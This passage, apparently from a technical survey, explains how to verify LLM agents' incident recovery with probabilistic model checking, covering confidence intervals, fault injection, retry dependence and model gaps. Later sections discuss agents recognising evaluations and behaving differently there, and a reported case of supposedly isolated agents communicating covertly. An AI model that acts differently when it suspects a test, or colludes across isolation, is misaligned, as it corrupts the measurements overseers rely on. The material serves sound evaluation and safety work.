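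| 4 | `write_fix` | Same patch, same two failures | REPEATING |
| 5 | `read_range` | Code it has already read | REPEATING |
| 6 | `discard_hypothesis` | No hypothesis left | REPLANNING |
| 7 | `express_hypothesis` | Suspects the time zone | WORKING |

The repair stages that AgentGuard uses wouldn't work here, because an agent can be trying to fix the bug whether or not it is getting anywhere. The team needs states that separate progress from repetition:

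- WORKING: the last call produced something new, such as unread code, a new hypothesis or a different test result. This state also includes a successful fix.
- REPEATING: the last call produced nothing new.
- REPLANNING: during an incident, the agent has dropped its hypothesis and doesn't yet have another.
- FAILED: the agent has given up or used up its budget.

An incident starts when the agent enters REPEATING from WORKING and ends when it returns to WORKING or reaches FAILED. Each step is one tool call. The incident in the log starts at call 4 and ends at call 7, so recovery took three calls.

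Suppose the team's logs contain 175 incidents, with these transitions:

| From | to WORKING | to REPEATING | to REPLANNING | to FAILED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REPEATING (400 visits) | 80 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| REPLANNING (125 visits) | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Dividing each count by the number of visits gives the probabilities for the PRISM model:

```
dtmc

module repair
  // 0 = WORKING, 1 = REPEATING, 2 = REPLANNING, 3 = FAILED
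  s : [0..3] init 1;

  [] s=0 -> (s'=0);
  [] s=1 -> 0.20:(s'=0) + 0.50:(s'=1)
          + 0.25:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [] s=2 -> 0.60:(s'=0) + 0.20:(s'=1) + 0.20:(s'=2);
  [] s=3 -> (s'=3);
endmodule

label "recovered" = s=0;
```

WORKING is absorbing because the model covers a single incident. To check whether the agent stays recovered, the team would have to add the probability of moving from WORKING back to REPEATING.

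If the agent has to recover within 6 tool calls with probability at least 0.8, the requirement is:

```
P>=0.8 [ F<=6 "recovered" ]
```

The probability is 0.821, so the agent passes. With a deadline of 5 calls it would be 0.782, and the agent would fail. With no deadline it is 0.886, which matches the share of incidents that ended in recovery (155 of 175).

The team can also use the model to look for ways to improve the agent. In the model, an agent with six calls left recovers in time with probability 0.941 if it is in REPLANNING and 0.821 if it is in REPEATING. Prompting the agent to drop its hypothesis as soon as it starts repeating itself may therefore help. But the agent may have dropped its hypothesis mainly in the easier incidents, so the team would need to try the prompt and collect new logs to find out whether it helps.

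Before relying on the result, the team should count how many of the 175 incidents ended in recovery within 6 calls. The model predicts about 144. If the count is much lower, the states probably leave out something that affects recovery, such as how long the agent has been repeating itself.

The rule for labelling incidents also affects the deadline. A single unproductive call may be harmless, so the team might wait for three in a row before labelling an incident. The clock would then start two calls later, and a deadline of six calls would allow eight from the first unproductive one. In a finished log, the team can mark the first of the three calls as the start of the incident, but a live monitor can't do this when that call occurs because the next two haven't happened yet.

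The label for recovery needs as much care. At call 7 the agent has a new hypothesis, but the failed patch from call 4 may still be in the code. If so, the next test results will reflect both patches, and the agent could reject a correct fix. The team could require that the agent also remove the failed patch before it counts as recovered. Returning to a saved state may not remove the patch, since the agent may have saved that state after the mistake.

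## How much data does a model learned from traces need?

A model checker's result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. Suppose the refund team took the 0.60 in its table from 100 observed steps in DEGRADED, 60 of which led straight to OK. The 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. If the true value is 0.55, and the agent stays in DEGRADED with probability 0.30 instead of 0.25, it recovers within 4 steps with probability 0.894 rather than 0.906, so PRISM, using the table's estimates, would pass an agent that should fail.

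Such errors are common with 100 observations. If the team knows the other probabilities, the agent passes whenever the estimate is at least 0.573, which takes at least 58 immediate recoveries in 100 steps. An agent with a true value of 0.55 reaches 58, and wrongly passes, about 31% of the time. An agent with a true value of 0.60 should pass, but it gets fewer than 58 about as often.

### Carrying the uncertainty through to the result

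Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, warn that verification compounds errors in estimated probabilities in ways that are hard to predict. Their method, FACT, computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability and uses these to compute one for the property being checked. For the refund agent, this is easy with the formula for D(4) from parametric model checking. The recovery probability rises with x, the chance of immediate recovery, so the formula only has to be evaluated at the two ends of the interval for x. The table assumes that 60% of the observed steps led to OK and that the team knows the other probabilities.

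| Observed steps in DEGRADED | 95% interval for x | Probability of recovery within 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.497–0.697 | 0.876–0.923 |
| 1,000 | 0.569–0.631 | 0.899–0.912 |
| 10,000 | 0.590–0.610 | 0.904–0.908 |

When the interval contains the threshold, the team can't tell from the data whether the agent passes. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) notes that this can happen when there are few observations or when the user asks for high confidence. Here even 1,000 steps are slightly too few, and the team would need about 1,300.

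The intervals for x come from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also uses. If n of N observed steps took a given transition, and γ is the acceptable probability that the interval misses the true value, the limits are:

```
lower = Beta⁻¹(γ/2;     n,     N − n + 1)
upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − γ/2; n + 1, N − n)
```

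Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. The lower limit is 0 if n = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if n = N. Other formulas, such as Wilson's, can give narrower intervals, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson because Wilson intervals can miss the true value more often than they should, especially when that value is near 0 or 1.

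Researchers who check vision-based systems have the same problem, since they use a limited set of examples to estimate how often the perception component is right. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies FACT to such estimates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) replaces the estimates with intervals before model checking, and notes that earlier approaches used them directly in the model.

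### The worst case over all plausible probabilities

In practice, the team has to estimate every probability, not just x. If it computed five 95% intervals, the chance that at least one missed its true value could be as high as 25%. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) describe the standard solution in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, which is to divide the total error probability by the number of intervals. With five intervals and a total error probability of 5%, each interval needs 99% confidence.

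| Transition | Observed | 99% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DEGRADED to OK | 60 of 100 | 0.47–0.72 |
| DEGRADED to DEGRADED | 25 of 100 | 0.15–0.38 |
| DEGRADED to HELP | 10 of 100 | 0.04–0.20 |
| DEGRADED to LOST | 5 of 100 | 0.01–0.14 |
| HELP to OK | 50 of 100 | 0.37–0.63 |

A Markov chain with intervals in place of probabilities is an interval Markov chain, and adding choices makes it an interval MDP. The checker computes a guaranteed minimum by assuming the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

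```
V(s, k) = max over actions a of
          min over distributions μ allowed for (s, a) of
          Σ μ(s') V(s', k−1)
```

V(s, k) is the guaranteed probability of recovering within k steps from state s. The checker computes it with the backward recursion used earlier, but with an added inner minimum. To find that minimum, it gives each next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the next states with the lowest values, up to their upper limits. From DEGRADED, this always gives LOST a probability of 0.14 and OK only 0.47.

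For a deadline of 4 steps, the guaranteed minimum probability of recovery is about 0.75. The same calculation with the best probabilities instead of the worst gives 0.98, so 100 observations of each state are too few to show whether the agent meets a threshold of 0.9. The range is somewhat wider than necessary because the calculation chooses the worst probabilities separately at each step, although a real agent with fixed probabilities can't switch between them. With three steps left, the worst case is a high chance of moving to HELP, and with four steps left it is a high chance of staying in DEGRADED.

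Schnitzer and colleagues reduce this pessimism by using known connections between the probabilities. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance of successful communication at each position depends on the reliability of both channels, in proportions the engineer knows. Data from one position therefore narrow the estimates for the others, even those the rover has never visited. On their benchmarks, this gave much tighter results than separate intervals. Finding the best strategy with such connections is NP-hard in general, so they use approximations that can only make the guarantee more cautious. The method relies on the engineer being right about the connections.

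When the agent has a choice, taking the maximum over actions gives a robust strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Whether the refund agent should escalate or retry with five steps left depends on how quickly people respond. A team that knew only that the per-step probability of a response was between 0.3 and 0.5 would retry, because escalating guarantees only a 0.760 probability of recovering in time.

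### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which describes what the team believes about the probabilities before seeing the data, and update it with the observations. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses the updated distribution to compute the probability that the system satisfies a PCTL formula:

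```
C = ∫ p(θ | data) dθ,  over all θ for which the formula holds
```

Here θ stands for the unknown probabilities in the model. If x is the only unknown in the refund agent, the formula holds when x ≥ 0.573. Suppose the team starts with a prior that treats all values of x as equally likely, then records whether each step led to OK. C is about 0.70 after 60 immediate recoveries in 100 steps, and about 0.96 after 600 in 1,000. These values may be easier to act on than "undecided", but they depend on the prior. After 55 recoveries in 100 steps, C is 0.31 with the same prior, but it would be 0.52 if the team had given its initial estimate of 0.60 the weight of 100 earlier observations.

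*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* also uses Bayesian updates for the dressing robot described earlier, but it puts a single updated value for each probability into its formulas. Its checks can therefore go wrong in the same way as the refund team's. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) supports both Bayesian and conventional estimates in systems made of several models. In its dressing example, one model gives the probability that the robot picks up the garment within 90 seconds, and another uses this probability as an input. An error in the estimated picking rate would affect the results of both models.

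### How many samples keep the error small?

A team planning its data collection needs to know the sample size in advance. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds provide one that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimate is within ε of the true value. For a simple proportion, such as the share of incidents that end in timely recovery, the earlier formula for the number of simulated runs applies. With δ = 0.05, it gives 185 incidents for an error ε of 0.1 and 738 for an error of 0.05. Borderline agents require far more incidents, just as they required more runs in simulation.

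If the team estimates transition probabilities instead, errors can build up over the steps. If the estimated probability of moving from any state to any set of next states is within ε of the true one, the resulting probability of recovering within T steps is off by at most Tε. Without a deadline there is no such limit, and small errors in a state that the agent rarely leaves can change the result completely. ProbGuard's PAC bounds required at least 185 runs per model, but it used 30.

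These guarantees assume that the team fixes the sample size beforehand. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that the guarantees fail if the team checks after each batch of data and stops once the interval is narrow enough. They compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and they found the mistake in most earlier work on MDPs with unknown probabilities. With some stopping rules, the final interval is certain to miss the true value. The guarantees also fail for a monitor that re-checks its model as new transitions arrive and acts on the first favourable result.

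One remedy is to divide the error probability among the checks, for example 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the next, and so on. This keeps the total at or below 0.05 but makes the intervals wider than necessary. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose intervals are all correct at once with the required confidence, however long the sampling continues. Together with their other improvements, this reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 50 compared with the best previous method.

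### Transitions missing from the traces

If none of 100 observed steps from HELP led to LOST, the simple estimate of that transition's probability is zero, but the true probability could still be up to 0.03 at 95% confidence. A very unlikely transition has little effect on the probability of recovering within a short deadline. For example, a transition with a probability of one in a million per step changes the probability of recovering within 4 steps by at most four in a million.

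Without a deadline, the probability of recovery can be 0 or 1 depending on whether a single transition is possible. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that has only ever come up tails. If heads is possible at all, it will eventually appear with probability 1, and otherwise it never will. No finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, watching an agent loop for 10,000 steps doesn't show whether it can ever leave the loop. To get a guarantee, the team must know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for those that are.

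Smoothing, the method described earlier for ProbGuard, adds a small number α, usually 1, to the count of every possible transition:

```
estimate = (n + α) / (N + kα)
```

n is the number of times the transition occurred, N is the number of observed steps from that state, and k is the number of possible next states. The added counts hardly matter with a lot of data, but with 100 observations they can change the result. For DEGRADED, smoothing changes the estimate for immediate recovery from 60/100 to 61/104 and the estimate for loss from 5/100 to 6/104. The probability of recovery within 4 steps falls from 0.906 to 0.895, so the agent fails the requirement, even though no transition was missing from its data.

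The distortion is worse in states where the agent stays for a long time. Suppose the log covers 10,000 short steps in HELP, during which a person rescued the agent five times and it was never lost. Smoothing gives rescue a count of 6 and loss a count of 1, so in the model, one wait in seven ends in LOST. Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with ProbGuard's driving models, in which the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. With smoothing, the PAC bound required an impractical number of runs, so they used unsmoothed frequencies for those models.

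An interval from zero to an upper limit better describes the probability of a transition that nobody has seen. The worst-case calculation for a recovery deadline can use this interval directly. More complex requirements, such as recovering from every incident in a run that never ends, are harder to check because the transition may or may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that verification then resembles a game and needs a special kind of automaton to represent the requirement.

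### Causing incidents on purpose

Normal operation may provide very few incidents to learn from. An agent that degrades once a month would take about 25 years to produce 300 incidents. Teams therefore use fault injection, deliberately causing faults by, for example, making a tool return errors. The tests of Znn.com and DCAS worked this way, and Dong and colleagues added noise to their robot's sensor readings.

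Fault injection provides data on what happens after a fault, but not on how often faults occur. The mix of injected faults can also bias the estimated recovery probability. Suppose the refund agent recovers within 4 steps with probability 0.96 after a failed call and 0.78 when the payment system is slow. If 70% of real incidents are failed calls and the rest are slowdowns, the overall probability is 0.906. A team that injects equal numbers of both faults would get 0.87 and reject the agent. A team that injects more than 70% failed calls, perhaps because they are easier to produce, would overestimate the agent's chance of recovery.

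The team can correct for this by estimating the recovery probability separately for each kind of fault and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in normal operation. These weights are also uncertain. In this example, the agent meets its requirement only if at least two thirds of real incidents are failed calls. If the log contains 20 incidents and 14 are failed calls, the 95% interval for the share of failed calls runs from 0.46 to 0.88.

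Weighting doesn't correct for differences between injected and real faults of the same kind. A tester may inject an error at the start of a fresh conversation, whereas a real agent often degrades after a long one, with old error messages and half-finished work still in its context. Injecting the same error in the same conversation 300 times gives much less information than 300 different incidents. Injecting faults at random points in recorded conversations would be better.

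### Counting recoveries directly

A team with enough complete incidents can skip the model and count how many ended in timely recovery. If all N did, the team can be 95% confident that the agent meets the threshold p when p^N is at most 0.05, because an agent that only just misses the threshold would produce N timely recoveries in a row with probability close to p^N.

| Threshold | Independent incidents needed, none late |
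| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

The number for a threshold of 0.9 rises to 46 with one late recovery and to 61 with two. The team has to choose the test in advance, because extending it after each late recovery would be another case of checking until the result looks right.

An agent that barely meets the requirement will probably fail such a short test. The refund agent, whose true probability of recovering in time is 0.906, has only about a 6% chance of doing so in 29 incidents in a row. The team would need about 5,900 incidents to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that this probability exceeds 0.9. For borderline agents, improving recovery may take less work than collecting the evidence.

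Counting doesn't require the Markov assumption, and the only states that have to be chosen are those that mark recovery and the start of an incident. But the incidents must be representative of future use and independent of each other. Thirty incidents during the same payment outage are closer to one observation than to thirty.

A model can also use incomplete incidents. If an operator interrupts the agent after two steps, those steps still contribute to the transition counts. A direct count has no result for that incident, and leaving it out may make the agent look better, because operators are more likely to interrupt slow recoveries. The model can give results for deadlines longer than the recorded incidents. If the log contains both retries and escalations, the model can compare strategies that the agent has never followed from start to finish.

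How much data a model saves depends on the agent. For the refund agent, estimating the transition probabilities from complete incidents and computing the result would take about 5,100 incidents instead of 5,900. The saving is small because most incidents last only one step. It can be much larger when several things must go wrong for a recovery to be late. Suppose another agent has time for three attempts, and 10 of 200 recorded attempts failed. The probability that an attempt fails is then at most 0.085 with 95% confidence. If attempts are independent, all three fail with probability at most 0.0006, so 200 attempts are enough to support a threshold of 0.999. A direct count would need 2,995 incidents.

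If the deadline is fixed and complete incidents are plentiful, counting them is better. A model is more useful when incidents are scarce or incomplete, or when the team is still choosing a deadline or strategy. But the model needs less data only because it makes assumptions, and these can be wrong. If one payment outage makes all three attempts fail, the true probability of a late recovery could be close to 0.05 instead of 0.0006. Recording more single attempts would not correct the model, whereas a count of whole incidents would include the outages.

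## When can a passed check be wrong about the real agent?

A model checker can compute the right probability for a model that leaves out something important about the agent. More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if two different situations share a state in the model, or if the agent has changed since the team recorded its logs.

### Easy and hard incidents in one state

Suppose half of an agent's incidents are easy, such as a mistyped order number, and have a 0.9 chance of recovery at each step. The other half are hard, such as a misunderstood request, and have a 0.3 chance at each step. The log labels both as DEGRADED, so the model has a single state for them.

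Easy incidents last 1.1 steps on average and hard ones last 3.3, so three quarters of the recorded steps come from hard incidents. The pooled estimate of the chance of recovery per step is therefore 0.45.

| Deadline (steps) | Recovery probability in the model | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 0.908 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.986 |

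With a deadline of 4 steps and a threshold of 0.9, the model passes an agent that should fail. Comparing mean recovery times would not reveal the error, because the mean is 2.2 steps for both the model and the real agent. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. From 10,000 recorded steps, the team would compute a 95% interval of 0.902 to 0.915 for the recovery probability, which lies entirely above the threshold and excludes the true value.

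Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe the same effect in language models that attempt a problem many times. They used 128 maths problems and 159 prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems can fall much more slowly, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. For example, if the problems' chances of success per attempt were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing k times in a row would be 1/(k+1). Reducing that to 1% would take 99 attempts, whereas seven would be enough if every problem had a 0.5 chance of success per attempt.

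The simplest fix is to count recoveries separately by how long the incident has lasted. In the example, 60% of incidents end at the first step, but only 33% of later steps lead to recovery. If the team splits DEGRADED into "first step" and "later", the model gives a 0.878 probability of recovery within 4 steps, close to the true 0.880, even though it still doesn't separate hard incidents from easy ones.

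*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes two automatic tests for this kind of problem. One test fits two models and compares them. In the first model, the next state depends only on the present state, and in the second it also depends on the state before. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. With 100 incidents from the example, the second model would gain about 17 points for its better fit and lose 2 for its extra parameters, so the test would reject the single state.

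The other test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, compares the times to success in the model with those in the traces. It is less sensitive here because the largest gap between the two distributions is 0.15, and with 30 incidents the test rejects only gaps above about 0.25. A team can therefore pass this test simply because it has little data. The paper's fitted chains passed on all seven agent frameworks tested, but those traces came from controlled simulations. The paper leaves raw traces from the usual agent benchmarks to future work.

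If nothing in the log distinguishes the kinds of incident, the team can use a hidden-state model, which tracks the probability of each kind. After one failed step, the incident in the example is hard with probability 0.875, and the chance of recovering in the remaining three steps is 0.70, whereas the single-state model would still give 0.834. But the team has to estimate more probabilities for a hidden-state model. If the agent also has choices, the model is much harder to solve because the best action depends on how likely each hidden state is.

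### Retries that affect each other

A language-model agent usually keeps a record of its failed attempts in its context, the text it receives as input. If that record makes the next attempt worse, the chance of recovery depends on how many times the agent has already failed.

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one succeeds. It analyses a language model that writes programs and a verifier that checks them. The process has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats), and proving the program correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries the same stage again. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts when δ = 0.5.

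A deadline of 8 attempts would be a poor choice, however, because the process has only a 0.637 probability of finishing by then. Raising that to 0.99 takes 17 attempts. The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of taking more than k attempts, but it is wrong for a process with several stages. For δ = 0.5 and k = 8, the bound is about 0.03, while the true probability is 0.363.

The paper reports that more than 90,000 trials matched the theory. In each trial, a program added up four random waiting times without running a language model. Every waiting time was drawn with the same constant success rate δ, so the average total had to come out near 4/δ. The paper acknowledges that a real model's performance may drift as its context fills up, and leaves tests on real models to future work.

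#### Does the success rate stay constant?

In most measurements, an agent's chance of fixing an error falls over repeated attempts. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 language models repeatedly debug their own programs and found that most lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Many of these models are small or old by now. Clearing the conversation and starting again from the original problem helped.

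But a falling rate doesn't show that failures cause further failures. Adnan and Kuhn's measure, which comes from *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), is the number of problems solved at each attempt divided by the number still unsolved. The easy problems get solved first, so this rate falls even if attempts don't affect each other. In the example with easy and hard incidents, the agent has no memory, yet its recovery rate drops from 0.60 at the first step to 0.38 at the second and 0.31 at the third.

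The same ambiguity affects Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*. The coding agent Verdent solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent and all problems equally hard, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang explains the shortfall with a model in which a failure lowers the success rate of all later attempts:

```
P(success within K attempts) = p0 + (1 − p0) [1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]
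```

Here p0 is the chance of success at the first attempt, and p1 is the chance at each later attempt. With p0 = 0.761, the formula matches the data if p1 is 0.113. Yang reports an error below 0.001, but a single free parameter such as p1 can always be adjusted to match one number.

A model in which failures don't affect later attempts fits just as well. If the agent can solve only 81.2% of the problems, each with probability 0.937 per attempt, it would also have solved 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three. Yang calculates that clearing the context before each retry would let the agent solve 21% more problems, but under this explanation it would make no difference. Yang's figures for agents that start each attempt afresh suggest that problem difficulty matters a lot. One of them, USEagent, would have solved 86.7% within five attempts if its attempts were independent, but it solved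 49.5%.

#### Experiments that change the context

Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a model the same problem with and without errors in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a very simple task, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. They replaced part of the model's history with wrong answers and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. However, earlier errors did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

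*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong solutions in the context make reasoning models less accurate on harder tasks. The paper tested 11 models on maths, science, code and puzzles, giving them one or two wrong solutions and an instruction to check these first. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20 percentage points. On a set of difficult competition problems from 2024, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. The strongest models lost little, though the paper tested them only on small sets of maths problems. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. Cleaning up the context and extra training helped, but neither restored full accuracy.

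Models also tend to repeat mistakes already in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that more than 75% of the wrong answers seven open-weight models gave to multiple-choice science questions were repeats of this kind. An agent that does this resembles the refund agent repeating its failed call.

A constant retry rate may be a reasonable assumption for a strong model on an easy task, but a team should measure the rate for its own agent. Suppose the refund agent's chance of immediate recovery is 0.60 at the first retry and 0.40 afterwards, with the difference added to its chance of staying in DEGRADED. It then recovers within 4 steps with probability 0.877, instead of 0.906 with a constant rate. Splitting DEGRADED by the number of failed attempts corrects the prediction, whatever causes the drop. The team needs an experiment to decide whether the agent should clear its context, such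 as clearing it in a random half of incidents.

Engineers can also design the loop so that retries stay independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a procedure in which every attempt starts from the last accepted result and rejected attempts leave no trace. If a checker rejects each attempt with probability at most ρ, and an accepted result is wrong with probability at most α, a step with R attempts succeeds with probability at least:

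```
(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)
```

With ρ = 0.4, R = 4 and α = 0.05, the guarantee is 0.926. More attempts can't raise it above 0.95, because they don make the checker better at detecting wrong results. If the agent uses tools, starting the next attempt with a clean context isn't enough, because the failed attempt may have left behind a changed file or a payment that the next one has to deal with.

### When the agent or its surroundings change

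A check applies to the agent that produced the traces. The agent changes when a developer updates the language model, adds a tool or rewrites a prompt, and even a small rewording can matter.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested what language models do after a tool call times out. The call may have gone through, so repeating it could pay a customer twice. Many services prevent this with an idempotency key, a code sent with the request that lets the service detect and ignore a repeat, provided the agent sends the same key again. When the prompt also contained an extra key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions if the extra one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 if it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. The tasks were synthetic, but a developer who changed such a label probably wouldn't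 expect to have to check the agent again.

The environment can change too. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* reports that physical disturbances in its household tests roughly tripled recovery cost, from 11.6 to 36.3, even in successful runs. A team that tracks only success rate could miss such a change. Two methods in the tests had nearly the same success rate, 56.3% and 55.8%, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8.

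Sometimes only the mix of incidents changes. The agent with easy and hard incidents meets a threshold of 0.9 if at most about 41% of its incidents are hard. A new product that brings in more complicated requests could raise the share of hard incidents above this limit.

Re-checking the model during operation helps, but only after enough new incidents. Suppose an update lowers the refund agent's chance of immediate recovery from 0.60 to 0.50, which reduces the probability of recovery within 4 steps to 0.878. To have a 90% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 210 observed steps in DEGRADED, or nearly 140 incidents. Treating every update as a new agent and testing it before release is safer.

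Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, applies this principle to a controller made of explicit rules. After a failure, the method changes one rule and tests the new version on simulation runs it hasn't used before. In an inventory-control example, one change repaired the fault, and the method rejected partial repairs that broke other limits. This is harder for a language model, because nobody can change one rule without affecting the others.

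The probabilities in the model come from ordinary use, so a passed check may not hold for an attacker. Even if half of the incidents in the log are easy, a customer can deliberately send only hard requests, and the agent then recovers in time with probability 0.760. To cover such attacks, the team can model the attacker's options as choices in an MDP and check the minimum probability, as with the worst-case strategies earlier. The result covers every attacker who is limited to those options, including one who waits for the worst moment. It may be far too pessimistic for ordinary customers, so the team may want separate thresholds for the two cases.

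### An agent that can recognise a test

Teams that inject faults to collect data assume that the agent handles an injected fault like a real one. But a language model may detect the difference from details such as a customer called "Test User" or an error message that appears at a suspiciously convenient point.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 0.83 chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models may well do better.

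An agent may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but even a small difference can matter. If the refund agent's chance of immediate recovery is 0.60 when it detects a likely test and 0.55 otherwise, with the other 0.05 going to DEGRADED, the team measures a recovery probability of 0.906, while the probability for customers is 0.894. The difference can arise without deception, for example if a model responds more carefully to prompts that look like exam questions.

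The best available response is to compare the agent's transition frequencies in tests with those in real use, for the same states. With 1,000 observed steps from each, a difference between frequencies of 0.60 and 0.55 would usually show up. Injecting faults into recorded conversations, as suggested earlier, also applies here. Neither method helps much with behaviour that appears only in rare and important situations, because ordinary operation provides too few of them to compare.

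### States and connections missing from the model

A model checker explores every state in the model but nothing outside it, so it can't find a problem that the modeller left out. Unintended connections between agents are easy to miss because a diagram of the system doesn't show them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated in an evaluation had communicated with each other. Any calculation that treated those agents as independent would have been wrong.

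Suppose two refund agents work on every incident, and the customer has to wait only if both miss the 4-step deadline. Each agent misses it with probability 0.094. If their failures are independent, both miss it with probability 0.0088, so the pair succeeds with probability 0.9912 and meets a threshold of 0.99. If they always fail together, the pair succeeds with probability 0.906, the same as one agent. Even a correlation of 0.015 between their failures brings the pair below the threshold.

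The team can avoid the assumption by using 0.094 as the upper limit on the probability of a joint failure, which holds however the agents influence each other. This limit is safe, but with it the analysis shows no benefit from the second agent. To justify a lower limit, the team has to count joint failures in the logs and test whether the agents are isolated. It can also add the suspected channel to the model and calculate the worst case over all the ways the agents could use it.

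Timeouts lead to a different kind of missing state. The refund agent's model uses the same OK state whether the agent has paid the refund once or twice. Suppose that in a fifth of the incidents where the agent recovers on its own, the original call had gone through and the retry paid the customer again. Then 16% of incidents end in a double payment within the deadline, and the probability of recovering in time without one is about 0.75, but the check still gives 0.906.

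*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a remedy for the agent, a wrapper around the tool that checks whether the original action took effect and allows a retry only if it didn't. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested, but it can still go wrong if the information it looks up is out of date. In the team's model, "paid twice" should be a separate state that doesn't count as recovered.

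These omissions are more common when a language model writes the formal model. In their survey of safety checks for agents, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 25–34% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A wrong translation can still be syntactically valid, so PRISM or Storm would check it without reporting an error.

A cautious modeller can add a state called UNKNOWN for anything in the log that fits no other state, and treat it like LOST. The model then gives a lower limit on the probability of recovery, at least for the situations that appeared in the log. The refund agent would fail the check if more than about one in 200 steps from DEGRADED led to UNKNOWN instead of OK.

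### Incidents that nobody notices

All the estimates so far come from recorded incidents. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the data, and they probably lasted the longest.

Detection can take months. SBS News reported in September 2026 on a case involving OpenAI and a Medicare portal. The access took place in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. If the deadline starts at detection, a response in August could still count as timely.

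Suppose the refund team's monitor misses 5% of incidents, and the agent doesn't recover from any of these by the deadline. The true probability of timely recovery is then 0.95 × 0.906, or 0.861. For that probability to stay above 0.9, the monitor must catch more than 99.3% of incidents.

The team can measure the monitor's detection rate by planting incidents and counting how many it finds. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99.3% of incidents, it would have to find about 430 planted incidents without missing one. The planted incidents also have to be as hard to notice as real ones, and the team can only plant kinds it has thought of.

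Another way to estimate how many incidents were missed is to compare two sources. If the monitor records 80 incidents, customers report 50, and 40 appear in both lists, the monitor detected 80% of the incidents that customers reported. If the two sources are independent, there were about 100 incidents, and both sources missed about 10. Both tend to miss subtle incidents, so the real total is probably higher.

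### Harm that stays after recovery

An agent that sends a customer's bank details to a stranger may be working normally again one step later, even though the stranger still has the details. This incident would satisfy a recovery requirement, because the agent returned to OK by the deadline.

As with the earlier limit on entering LOST, the team needs a separate requirement for such harm. For 1,000 steps of work, it could be:

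```
P<=0.01 [ F<=1000 "lost" ]
```

The refund agent passes its recovery check, but starting from OK, it has about a 73% chance of making an irreversible mistake in that time. Faster recovery would reduce this chance only to the extent that it shortens the time in which the agent can make such a mistake. It cannot prevent a leak that happens at the moment the incident begins.

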